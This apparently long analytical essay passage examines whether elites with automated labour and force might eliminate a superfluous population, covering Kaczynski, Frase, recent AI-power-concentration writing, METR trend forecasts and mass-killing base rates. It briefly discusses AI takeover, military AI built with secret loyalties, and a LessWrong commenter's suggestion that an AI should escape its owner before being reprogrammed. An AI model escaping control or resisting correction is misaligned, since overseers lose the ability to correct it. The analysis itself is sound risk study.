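One early statement of the elimination scenario comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many more over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) printed his long manifesto against industrial society on 19 September 1995. It made the decision jointly with *The New York Times*, and both papers acted under duress, hoping publication would end the bombings.

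In one passage Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. Either the machines then make their own decisions or people keep control of them. In the first case he declines to guess what the machines would do, but he thinks people might drift into such dependence that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the second, a tiny elite controls the large systems, as he thought it already did, with two differences. Better techniques give the elite more power over the masses, and because nobody needs human work any more, the masses become "a useless burden on the system". What happens next depends on the elite's character:

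- A ruthless elite may decide to exterminate the mass of humanity.
- A humane elite may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the masses die out.
- An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after everyone, with food, wholesome hobbies and "treatment" for the dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people might be happy in such a society, but that they would have the status of domestic animals.

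Extermination is one of three endings Kaczynski describes, and it happens only if the elite is ruthless. He doesn't say how likely that is. He calls the masses a burden but doesn't otherwise explain what even a ruthless elite would gain from killing them.

### How Joy read the passage

The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and left with a partial preprint. The passage troubled him more than anything else in the book, and he quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired*.

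Kurzweil's book identifies Kaczynski as the passage's author only on the following page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument", and that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions as they learned who had written the passage.

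Joy was right to keep the two judgements apart. The passage doesn't rely on Kaczynski's word, so his crimes are no evidence against it. His aims do matter a little, because elsewhere in the manifesto, as The Washington Post printed it, he advises revolutionaries to draw the line of conflict between ordinary people and the "power-holding elite", and to avoid blaming the public. A story in which the elite might exterminate the public suits that strategy very well, which is a reason to ask whether he picked the ending for effect. However, he also tells followers never to distort facts when addressing thoughtful people.

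Joy distinguished less carefully between kinds of danger. He described Kaczynski's vision as a case of unintended consequences, like bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. That fits the drift into dependence but not extermination, which somebody has to decide on. Joy then turned to robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that copy themselves, and to a misuse scenario in which individuals might use them for mass destruction.

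He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Nobody in Moravec's story decides to kill anyone. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

### Frase's exterminism

Peter Frase named the scenario "exterminism" in his book *Four Futures* (2016). He assumes that machines can do most human work, then describes four possible futures based on whether ecological damage leaves the world with scarcity or abundance and whether society is equal or hierarchical. Exterminism is the future with scarcity and hierarchy.

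In *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Karlin interviewed Frase about how elites might come to eliminate a population they no longer need. Frase argues that bosses and workers have always fought over their shares but have needed each other, and that robots could end the bosses' need for workers. If resources are also so scarce that a decent life for the masses would lower the standard of living of the rich, the rich might wall themselves off behind drones and leave everyone else to die. Frase thinks this could happen through an open campaign of genocide or through "malign neglect", with people dying from wars, disasters and untreated disease.

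Frase does not predict any of this. A P2P Foundation review of the book quotes him calling his approach "deliberately hyperbolic", a set of simplified models meant to highlight present conflicts. Szetela, another reviewer, reports that Frase isn't interested in which future is most likely and expects a mixture of all four. By Frase's own account, then, exterminism is close to a purely rhetorical extreme. Yet he told Karlin that many of his readers seem to find it the most plausible of the four. Critics who attack Frase for forecasting genocide have misread him, as have any of those readers who think he offered evidence that it is coming.

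The book's most useful addition is its claim that whether the powerful want people gone depends partly on whether the machines produce enough for everyone. In the future that Frase calls "rentism", the same elite owns the same machines, but there is plenty for everyone. The rich have no reason to kill their customers, because they live by charging them for access.

The underlying idea predates both Frase and Kaczynski. According to a comment reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Four Futures*, Hannah Arendt worried near the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that automation would make large parts of the population "superfluous" as labour just as the technical means of killing had grown. Kaczynski also used the word "superfluous", as did Frase in a line about automation's "great danger" that the New Statesman quotes.

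Frase also borrowed a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who suggested in 1983 that workers might go the way of horses after the combustion engine. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, reports that the number of horses in the United States fell by 86%, from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Few horses live past 30, so owners could have brought about the whole decline over those sixty years by breeding fewer foals, although they did slaughter many. The figures are therefore consistent with both Kaczynski's humane elite and his ruthless one. Workers also differ from horses in that they can have votes, savings and relatives among the elite.

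### What the current versions predict

Most recent writing on the subject is about what happens to people's bargaining power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people because the state's income doesn't depend on them. If AI does the work and brings in the revenue, they argue, governments and companies will have little incentive to invest in people's education, health or freedom. Their core prediction is that the powerful will stop investing in people, which doesn't require killing anyone.

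In "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, any deaths would come from neglect, and the scenario doesn't require a scheming elite. In a short summary that YonatanK quotes in *Populectomy.ai*, Kulveit says that states and economies serve human interests largely because they need humans, and that both should be expected to serve those interests less once human thinking is no longer useful.

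Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* is an 80,000 Hours profile for people deciding what problem to spend a career on. It describes three ways a handful of people might come to make all the important decisions. They could use AI to seize existing institutions, grow so rich that they can bypass those institutions, or interfere with everyone else's ability to see what is going on.

The profile illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. By 2035 its executives steer national policy through AI systems that draft proposals, evaluate options and filter the news. They could seize control openly but don't need to, and nobody in the story dies.

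Hadshar does discuss mass atrocities as a possible consequence of people seizing power. People willing to seize power might be malevolent or extremely selfish, and even those who began with good intentions would have no incentive to keep considering anyone else once their position was secure. But Hadshar calls the reasoning about these specific harms "more brittle" than the intuition that a few people shouldn't hold everyone's future.

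YonatanK's essay *Populectomy.ai* does predict killing. It argues that large-scale civilisation exists because killing many people has always required many willing helpers. The helpers don't want to be killed, so cooperation has been a better strategy than elimination. YonatanK expects mass civilisation to end once a group can eliminate its rivals without human allies. The essay also argues that humanity would be better off with a very low population, which it might reach peacefully. Someone who sees a small population as an improvement may more easily believe that the powerful will agree.

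Drago, Laine, Kulveit and Hadshar all give reasons to think that most people could lose their leverage. Even if they are right, it takes a further argument to conclude that elites would exterminate those people. This distinction matters when people cite these works in support of one another.

### Six premises

Put together, the argument for elimination runs roughly as follows, and each step calls for a different kind of evidence.

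1. **Machines replace human labour.** The evidence is about what AI and robots can do and how fast that is changing. It has to cover nearly all the work the elite depends on, including growing food and repairing the robots. An elite that still needs ten million technicians has to keep ten million technicians reasonably content.
2. **A few people control the machines.** Here the evidence is about ownership, access to the best systems, and how quickly cheaper copies follow.
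3. **Force no longer needs human soldiers.** This is a question about armies and police forces: which jobs machines have taken over, whose orders they follow, and whether anyone along the way can still refuse.
4. **Everyone else loses their leverage.** The nearest evidence is how governments treat people whose work and taxes they don't need, and whether courts and elections still constrain rulers in such places.
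5. **Those in control gain from removing the rest, or don't care whether they live.** This takes evidence about motives and incentives.
6. **Nothing else stops it.** The obstacles include rival powers, laws, consciences and the AI systems themselves. This premise is the hardest to establish, because showing that five obstacles would fail says little about a sixth.

The P2P Foundation reviewer disputes the second premise and therefore considers exterminism utterly implausible. The reviewer argues that if the rich no longer needed other people, those people wouldn't need the rich either. Cheap machine tools and freely shared designs would let ordinary communities make what they need, so nobody could monopolise the means of survival.

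This objection is a good answer to starvation by exclusion, provided people still have land and energy, but a poor answer to an attack. A village with an excellent workshop can feed itself and still be defenceless against armed drones, so the objection works only if cheap machines spread military power as well as tools.

The scenario departs most from the past in its third premise. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone running a project that size has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce might not have to. The profile describes three ways such a leader could come to command military AI: designers might make the systems loyal to an official instead of the law, someone might build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack them. 80,000 Hours concedes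 that these scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that armies will be cautious, but worries that competition between great powers would push them to rush.

The first four premises can all be true while the fifth is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the first four has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then about 66%. If the fifth has a 2% chance given those four, and the sixth a 50% chance given the first five, the chance of elimination by this route is under 0.7%. The chance that most people lose their leverage is still about 66%, and dismissing the killing as absurd does not address that risk.

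Kaczynski's own passage describes other possible outcomes. His soft-hearted elite accepts the first four premises and keeps everyone alive. His humane elite also kills nobody, but it leaves the masses without descendants. 80,000 Hours adds a future in which people have no political power but live better than today's very rich, because those in charge permit it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar distinction, since machines that seize power could disempower humanity without making it extinct.

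How plausible these endings are depends a good deal on the cost of keeping people alive. At $3 a day each, supporting 8 billion people would take about $8.8 trillion a year, less than a tenth of what the world now produces. If automation multiplied output a hundredfold, it would take less than a thousandth. A few mildly generous owners could pay for everybody, unless the others prevented them. An owner who cares nothing for people won't spend even a thousandth on them, and the scarcity Frase describes would make the bill much larger. Still, the economic motive for elimination weakens as the machines make their owners richer.

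Fear is a more serious motive. Szetela quotes Frase's remark that once the rulers no longer depend on workers, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience". This is in tension with the fourth premise, though, because people who have lost all their leverage are not much of a danger. 80,000 Hours similarly observes that leaders who could never lose power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, which leaves spite and fanaticism as motives. If that is right, the worst period would be when an elite already has its robots but the public can still hurt it.

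Rejecting one of the six premises defeats this argument but doesn't make mass killing impossible, since rulers have also killed people whose labour they could have used. Not every precaution depends on all six, either. Ruth wanted a law against companies owning fleets of armed robots to keep the second and third premises from becoming true, so she didn't need to show that any executive wished to kill a city.

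### The exchange on LessWrong

YonatanK brought the argument to LessWrong in 2024, with an analogy from the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945. Some physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. YonatanK compares misaligned AI to such an accident, and successfully controlled AI to a bomb that works as intended and is then dropped on a city, whose people have little reason to celebrate the successful test.

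One commenter objected that a danger from people who misuse AI is no argument against a danger from AI acting by itself. YonatanK agreed, and said the two dangers add up. Another reply took the claim to be that if a rogue AI could nearly end the world, an equally powerful AI under one person's control could do the same. YonatanK rejected this reading, saying the scenario doesn't need an AI that powerful. New weapons and a changed economy could give groups that nobody now regards as dangerous both the means and the motive, even with automation well short of human-level general intelligence.

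In the same thread YonatanK called the technology "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", a much stronger claim than the argument can support. YonatanK made a more modest request in the June 2025 post offering a $500 bounty, asking readers to move the risk from "unacknowledged" to "examined and assigned objective weight", even if that weight turned out to be very low. YonatanK argued that even a low probability of so bad an outcome would justify some effort to prevent it, by the same logic that had justified early research on alignment.

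Several replies were about the sixth premise. Mitchell_Porter expected disarmament rather than extermination, and also doubted that anyone would get far enough ahead to have the choice, since so far in history there has always been a rival close behind. If someone did, Porter thought the opportunity would be brief, because AI would soon become superintelligent and rule in its owners' place. Porter considered genocide or war with AI weapons more likely than a clique killing the rest of humanity.

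Porter also drew a motive from Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*. In the novel, a laboratory uses a breakthrough in physics to seize world power. Plagues then kill most of humanity, and the new rulers monopolise advanced technology so that people can't destroy themselves again. Vinge hints that the rulers may have released the plagues. YonatanK welcomed the example but warned against trusting fiction on such points, because a novel needs oppressed heroes who can fight back, and a rational villain would avoid leaving any.

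Chris_Leong thought an aligned superintelligence could protect people far better than human institutions can, and that weaker defences would only buy time. That helps if the AI answers to everyone, or at least to someone who wants people protected, but in the elimination scenario it is aligned with the elites who carry out the killing.

Mars_Will_Be_Ours took the risk most seriously, putting it about level with the risk from misaligned superintelligence. In this commenter's scenario, narrow AI systems with roughly the instincts of insects run everything from the mines to the robot factories. The owners, selected for lack of empathy by a ruthless climb to the top, then decide that the people they have put out of work consume too much and might rebel. Mars_Will_Be_Ours thought that competition between elites made this less likely, because a major nation would object or choose another strategy.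 The commenter added that an AI with good values and a genocidal owner would try to escape before the owner could reprogram it, and that from the outside it would look exactly like an AI that had gone wrong.

The bounty paid Porter $150 and another commenter, Alexey Turchin, $175. None of the replies included a numerical estimate of the risk. Porter's "pretty unlikely" and Mars_Will_Be_Ours's comparison with superintelligence could reflect very different probabilities or fairly similar ones, depending on how likely each thought a takeover by misaligned AI was. Porter had said he did not know the odds of extinction from superintelligence.

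## What can an argument from trends show?

The argument that elites will eliminate an unneeded population begins with machines replacing human labour, and Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction depends on AI improving itself very quickly. Neither has happened yet, so people who take these scenarios seriously often point to a trend and argue about where it leads. This is extrapolation, and it has four steps:

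1. Choose something to measure.
2. Fit a curve to the measurements so far.
3. Continue the curve into the future.
4. Infer a consequence from the value it reaches.

The best-known example in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

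A task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours, is 6.5 doublings longer than one that takes 110 minutes. If the curve continues, AI will manage such tasks in early 2029 with a doubling time of seven months, or in mid-2027 with a doubling time of four months.

The fourth step requires more than the curve. To conclude that software engineers will lose their jobs in 2029, someone must also assume that the test resembles an engineer's job and that employers will accept a system that fails half the time.

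### Two curves that agree at first

Suppose weed covers one square metre of a lake and doubles every year. If nothing limits it, it covers 2^t square metres after t years. In a lake of K square metres, its growth must slow as it runs out of room, and a standard levelling-off (logistic) curve gives the area covered as K / (1 + (K − 1)/2^t) square metres.

| Year | No limit | Lake of 10,000 m² | Lake of 1,000 m² |
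|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

Someone who measures the weed for four years, with an error of even 5%, can't tell which column describes it. Ten years later, the largest forecast is 17 times the smallest.

METR doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to its data, partly because time horizons had shown no sign of slowing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, without such a sign, tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to predict a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists.

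Sceptics are right that no exponential goes on forever, but a limit prevents the harm only if it stops growth before the dangerous level. If the weed blocks boats once it covers 500 square metres, it does so around year 9 with no limit and around year 10 in the smaller lake, but never in a lake of 400 square metres.

Growth can also accelerate, sometimes without any part of the total speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's. A forecast that continued the 2024 rate would have been too low, but one that now continues the acceleration will be too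 high unless Anthropic's own growth speeds up.

### Did the AI trends continue?

So far, time horizons have grown faster than METR's original trend implied. Starting from o3, a doubling every seven months implies a time horizon of about four hours by December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results. The model reached 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By February 2026 the trend implied about five hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, took up a large share of computing budgets.

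The individual points are much less exact than a line on a graph suggests. Opus 4.5's time horizon falls to 27 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The upper end of its estimated range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the test is now a poor way to check whether the faster trend has lasted.

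Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this scale in November 2026.

METR used Anthropic's own version of this index to study progress inside the company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and published a report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also cautioned that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important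 stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The case for an acceleration depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's reasons why its own figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up.

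Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it depends on AI companies for access and computing credits.

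Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight because people had answered informal polls without much effort, and because one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

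### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

METR's report strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that drew partly on extrapolated trends. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, and their medians were somewhat later, but many readers took the title as a prediction. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that it is the wrong one. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

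In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

After that the dates moved closer again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update, which added evidence from revenue and productivity, brought the group's dates slightly closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed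 development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) This was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given that speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

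Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing good experiments, in a straight line puts the milestone between July and September 2027. Extending a graph of the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated puts it in late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains puts it in mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date when those futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

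The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use METR's or Anthropic's data. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst, several of them are wrong for the same reason. The full model also gave the present situation a very low probability. Keeping only its fastest futures means relying on unusual assumptions, and the ones that best fit November may not fit 2027. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

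In the forecasters' defence, they had published a probability for the event that surprised them, so others can compare their forecast with what happened. Few of their critics have made forecasts that can be checked this way. The forecasters' errors have also gone in both directions, which is some evidence against a fixed bias towards alarm but also suggests that their next update could change the forecast by years.

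Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move closer but gives the 2027 milestone somewhat less than even odds, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. In the earlier calculation from o3's time horizon, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brought the projected date for month-long tasks forward by more than a year and a half.

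Other criticisms are about the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people posting METR's curve as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar complaint in 2025 and argued that the curve was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, but most jobs aren't like that, and models do worse on messier work. The length of a task in METR's test, such as eight hours, is also the time a newcomer would need, not someone who knows the project. METR replies that it finds similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving, but at very different levels and from less robust data. So in some domains AI might be years behind its level in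 software and still be improving at a similar rate.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the deeper objection that nobody knows whether a step from 150 to 160 on an AI index is as large as one from 160 to 170. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same size anywhere on the thermometer. If later points on the index are easier to gain, "twice as fast" may be an illusion, and if they are harder, the pace has more than doubled. On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Time horizons use hours, which are equal steps, but they measure how hard tasks are for people, and an extra hour may be a small step or a huge one for a model.

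A forecaster doesn't need a scale with equal steps to predict when AI will pass some threshold, such as replacing human researchers. But they need to know where on the scale the threshold lies, and for systems that nobody has built, they have to guess where that is.

### Wages, wealth and horses

The elimination scenario also relies on social trends, mainly that workers are already losing ground to owners, which is broadly true in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers' pay and benefits averaged about 64% of business output between 1947 and 2000, but were about 54% in late 2025, the lowest share in the series. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of households held about 23% of household wealth in 1989 and about 32% in 2025. The poorer half holds around 2.5%.

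Part of the fall in labour's share of income comes from how statisticians count. A shopkeeper's income is partly wages and partly profit, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the decline up to then to the way the official figures split such income. Total pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If output doubles and the share falls from 64% to 54%, total pay rises by 69%.

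If labour's share of income kept falling at its past rate, the population would not become economically useless any time soon. The share fell ten points in 25 years, and at that rate it would reach zero around 2160. People who expect it to collapse in the next decade expect AI to break the trend, so the past decline is weak support for their view. It is better evidence on whether politics would stop such a collapse, since voters have not reversed the decline in 25 years.

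Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, also uses Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, but to make a point about social power. Horses are strong but have no say in whether they live, so when engines replaced them, their numbers collapsed and society hardly noticed. Turchin calls American men without college degrees the workhorses of the industrial era. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and their life expectancy has more recently fallen. He cites research in which economists blame the men's lost bargaining power more than supply and demand.

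So people do worse when they lose power, but these men still did far better than horses, for reasons that matter to the elimination scenario. People can vote. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet the government supports them, and politicians are nervous about cutting their pensions. Unlike horses, people can also own things, so a worker with a pension fund gains something when profits rise. Ownership gives the poorer half very little protection, because they own so little.

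People can also organise, and Turchin thinks they will, so the workhorse comparison leads him to expect upheaval rather than extermination. He expects AI to take work from lawyers in particular, who already outnumbered the jobs available. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010, and Turchin notes that a disproportionate share of revolutionary leaders were lawyers. In his view, societies with many educated people and no positions for them usually have a revolution, a civil war or both.

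But none of these protections is permanent. A vote only helps if the winner of an election can command the police, and a revolution only works if soldiers hesitate to fire. If machines replaced police and soldiers, people would become more like horses in the one respect that Turchin thinks matters. His wage figures can't show whether this will happen, because they come from a period when every army needed soldiers.

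### Slippery slopes

Ruth, who wanted a law against companies owning fleets of armed robots, thought that allowing the fleets would make worse things more likely later. This is a slippery-slope argument, not a continuation of a measured trend. Textbooks often list slippery-slope arguments as a fallacy because people use them to jump from a harmless first step to a disaster without explaining what connects the two.

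The law professor Eugene Volokh set out what might connect them in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He was interested in cases where one decision makes it more likely that other people will later take another, which the person making the first decision would oppose. Several of his mechanisms fit Ruth's case:

- The first step can make the next one cheaper. Once a company has bought a fleet to guard its warehouses, using it against a crowd costs almost nothing extra.
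- People may take the law as a guide to what is acceptable, so that a legal fleet comes to seem normal.
- Small changes attract little opposition. A company that goes from 10 robots to 10,000 in small steps may never face a public argument about 10,000.
- The first step can shift political power. A company with a fleet, and the profits from it, is better able to block a later ban.

If none of these mechanisms operates, Tom can reasonably reply that a society can allow armed guards and still forbid massacres.

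*The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) examines why people find some slippery-slope arguments convincing. It proposes that the strength of such an argument depends on how probable the feared outcome is and how bad it would be, as in any decision under risk. Its three experiments studied one source of that probability, which is that people who accept a borderline case as part of a category become readier to accept others like it. A slide therefore seems more likely when the first step and the feared outcome are similar. The results support the view that people have good reasons for judging some slippery-slope arguments stronger than others, but the experiments did not measure how often societies actually slide.

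A decision about the first step should depend on how much that step adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance over the next fifty years of an attack that kills everyone in a city of one million people is 0.1% if the law forbids the fleets and 0.3% if it allows them. Allowing them then adds 2,000 expected deaths. Tom can dispute either figure, or say that the fleets would save more than 2,000 lives. But he doesn't answer her by pointing out that an attack would still be very unlikely.

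### What AI can do and what its owners want

Even if we could perfectly forecast what AI will be able to do, we would not know what its owners will want. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from a handful in 1945 to around 70,000 in 1986, yet no state has used one in war since August 1945. Someone who extrapolated that growth would have been right about how many people governments could kill, but badly wrong if they had inferred from it how many governments would kill. Likewise, in the loss-of-control scenario, a model with a longer time horizon can carry out a longer plan, but whether it would use that ability against people depends on the goals it acquired in training.

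The elimination argument needs a premise about owners' motives as well as their ability to kill. The simplest is that owners in general will come to want the rest of the population gone. But it may be enough that one owner does, because if killing millions no longer takes willing helpers, that owner could act alone. The more owners there are with that power, the more likely it is that at least one wants to use it.

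Suppose each such owner has a 1% chance of wanting to, independently of the others. The risk is then 1% with one owner and about 39% with fifty, even though no individual has become more murderous. This assumes that the other 49 can't stop the one, which may well be false, since they would have strong reason to try. The result also depends on the 1%, which is invented, and no graph of AI capabilities can supply the real figure.

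## How often do those in power set out to destroy a population?

Many rulers have had unarmed people at their mercy, and history gives some idea of how often they killed them, though no ruler has yet commanded an army of obedient robots. Researchers use the term "mass killing" for the deliberate killing of a large number of defenceless civilians, usually by a state or a dominant group. Counts of mass killings depend heavily on how many deaths the definition requires and who the killers may be.

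About 1.4% of countries, or roughly two, see a new mass killing in a given year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). The project, a joint effort of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, counts a case when armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatants in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. The killers can be soldiers, rebels or militias, so some cases aren't the work of people in power. The count excludes attacks on another country's civilians, which are harder to forecast.

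### From one year to fifty

If every country had a 1.4% chance of a new mass killing each year, and no year affected the next, the chance of at least one in a given country over n years would be 1 − 0.986^n. That is about 13% over ten years, 34% over thirty and 51% over fifty.

Denmark probably does not have a 51% chance of a mass killing by the 2070s. The calculation assumes that every country faces the same risk, but in reality a few countries account for most of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of countries have a risk of 6.2% a year and the rest 0.2%. The average is still 1.4%, but only about 27% of countries would have a mass killing within fifty years, including nearly all of the high-risk countries and fewer than a tenth of the others.

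The yearly rate is uncertain too. The Early Warning Project's statistical model gives the average country a 1.6% risk over two years, or about 0.8% a year, which is little more than half the historical rate. At 0.8%, the fifty-year figure falls from 51% to 33%. But the coming decades could also be worse than past ones. Mass killing is much more common in wartime, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 armed conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946, according to Nova News' *Global conflicts reach 80-year high as civilian deaths surge in 2025*.

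The model uses more than 30 variables, such as population, censorship and recent coups, to find the countries that look most like those where mass killings began in the past. When the researchers tested it on years it had not learned from, about two-thirds of the countries with a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar first for 2025–26, followed by Chad and Sudan. India is fourth, with a 7.5% risk by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. China is 27th. The top 30 doesn't include the United States, any other rich democracy or any Gulf monarchy. The Early Warning Project's *Ranking of All Countries* describes the estimates for some countries near the bottom as "virtually indistinguishable from 0".

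That is reassuring about the next two years in the country where most leading AI companies are, but less so about the next thirty. The model can only detect kinds of danger that have occurred before, and none of its variables measures whether an army still needs soldiers.

A thousand deaths is also a very low bar for judging the elimination scenario. In a country of 50 million, it is one person in 50,000. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, use a threshold of 50,000 deaths. They cite a count of about 50 episodes worldwide since the Second World War, or less than one a year, which killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. The death tolls are disputed because researchers disagree about which deaths the killers intended.

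Most perpetrators of killing at this scale are governments. In *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) describe such killings as planned and typically coming at the end of a civil war. Their earlier paper reports that 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 involved mass killing, but none of the 23 wars between states did.

A run of 23 interstate wars without mass killing doesn't show that foreign conquerors never exterminate people. Such a run would happen about one time in twenty even if 12% of interstate wars involved mass killing. The period also leaves out the Second World War, when Germany murdered about six million Jews, most of them from countries it had invaded. A population can be in danger without rebelling. Esteban and colleagues mention Stalin's Soviet Union, China during the Cultural Revolution and Cambodia, where governments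 killed on a huge scale without facing armed opposition.

### When killing pays

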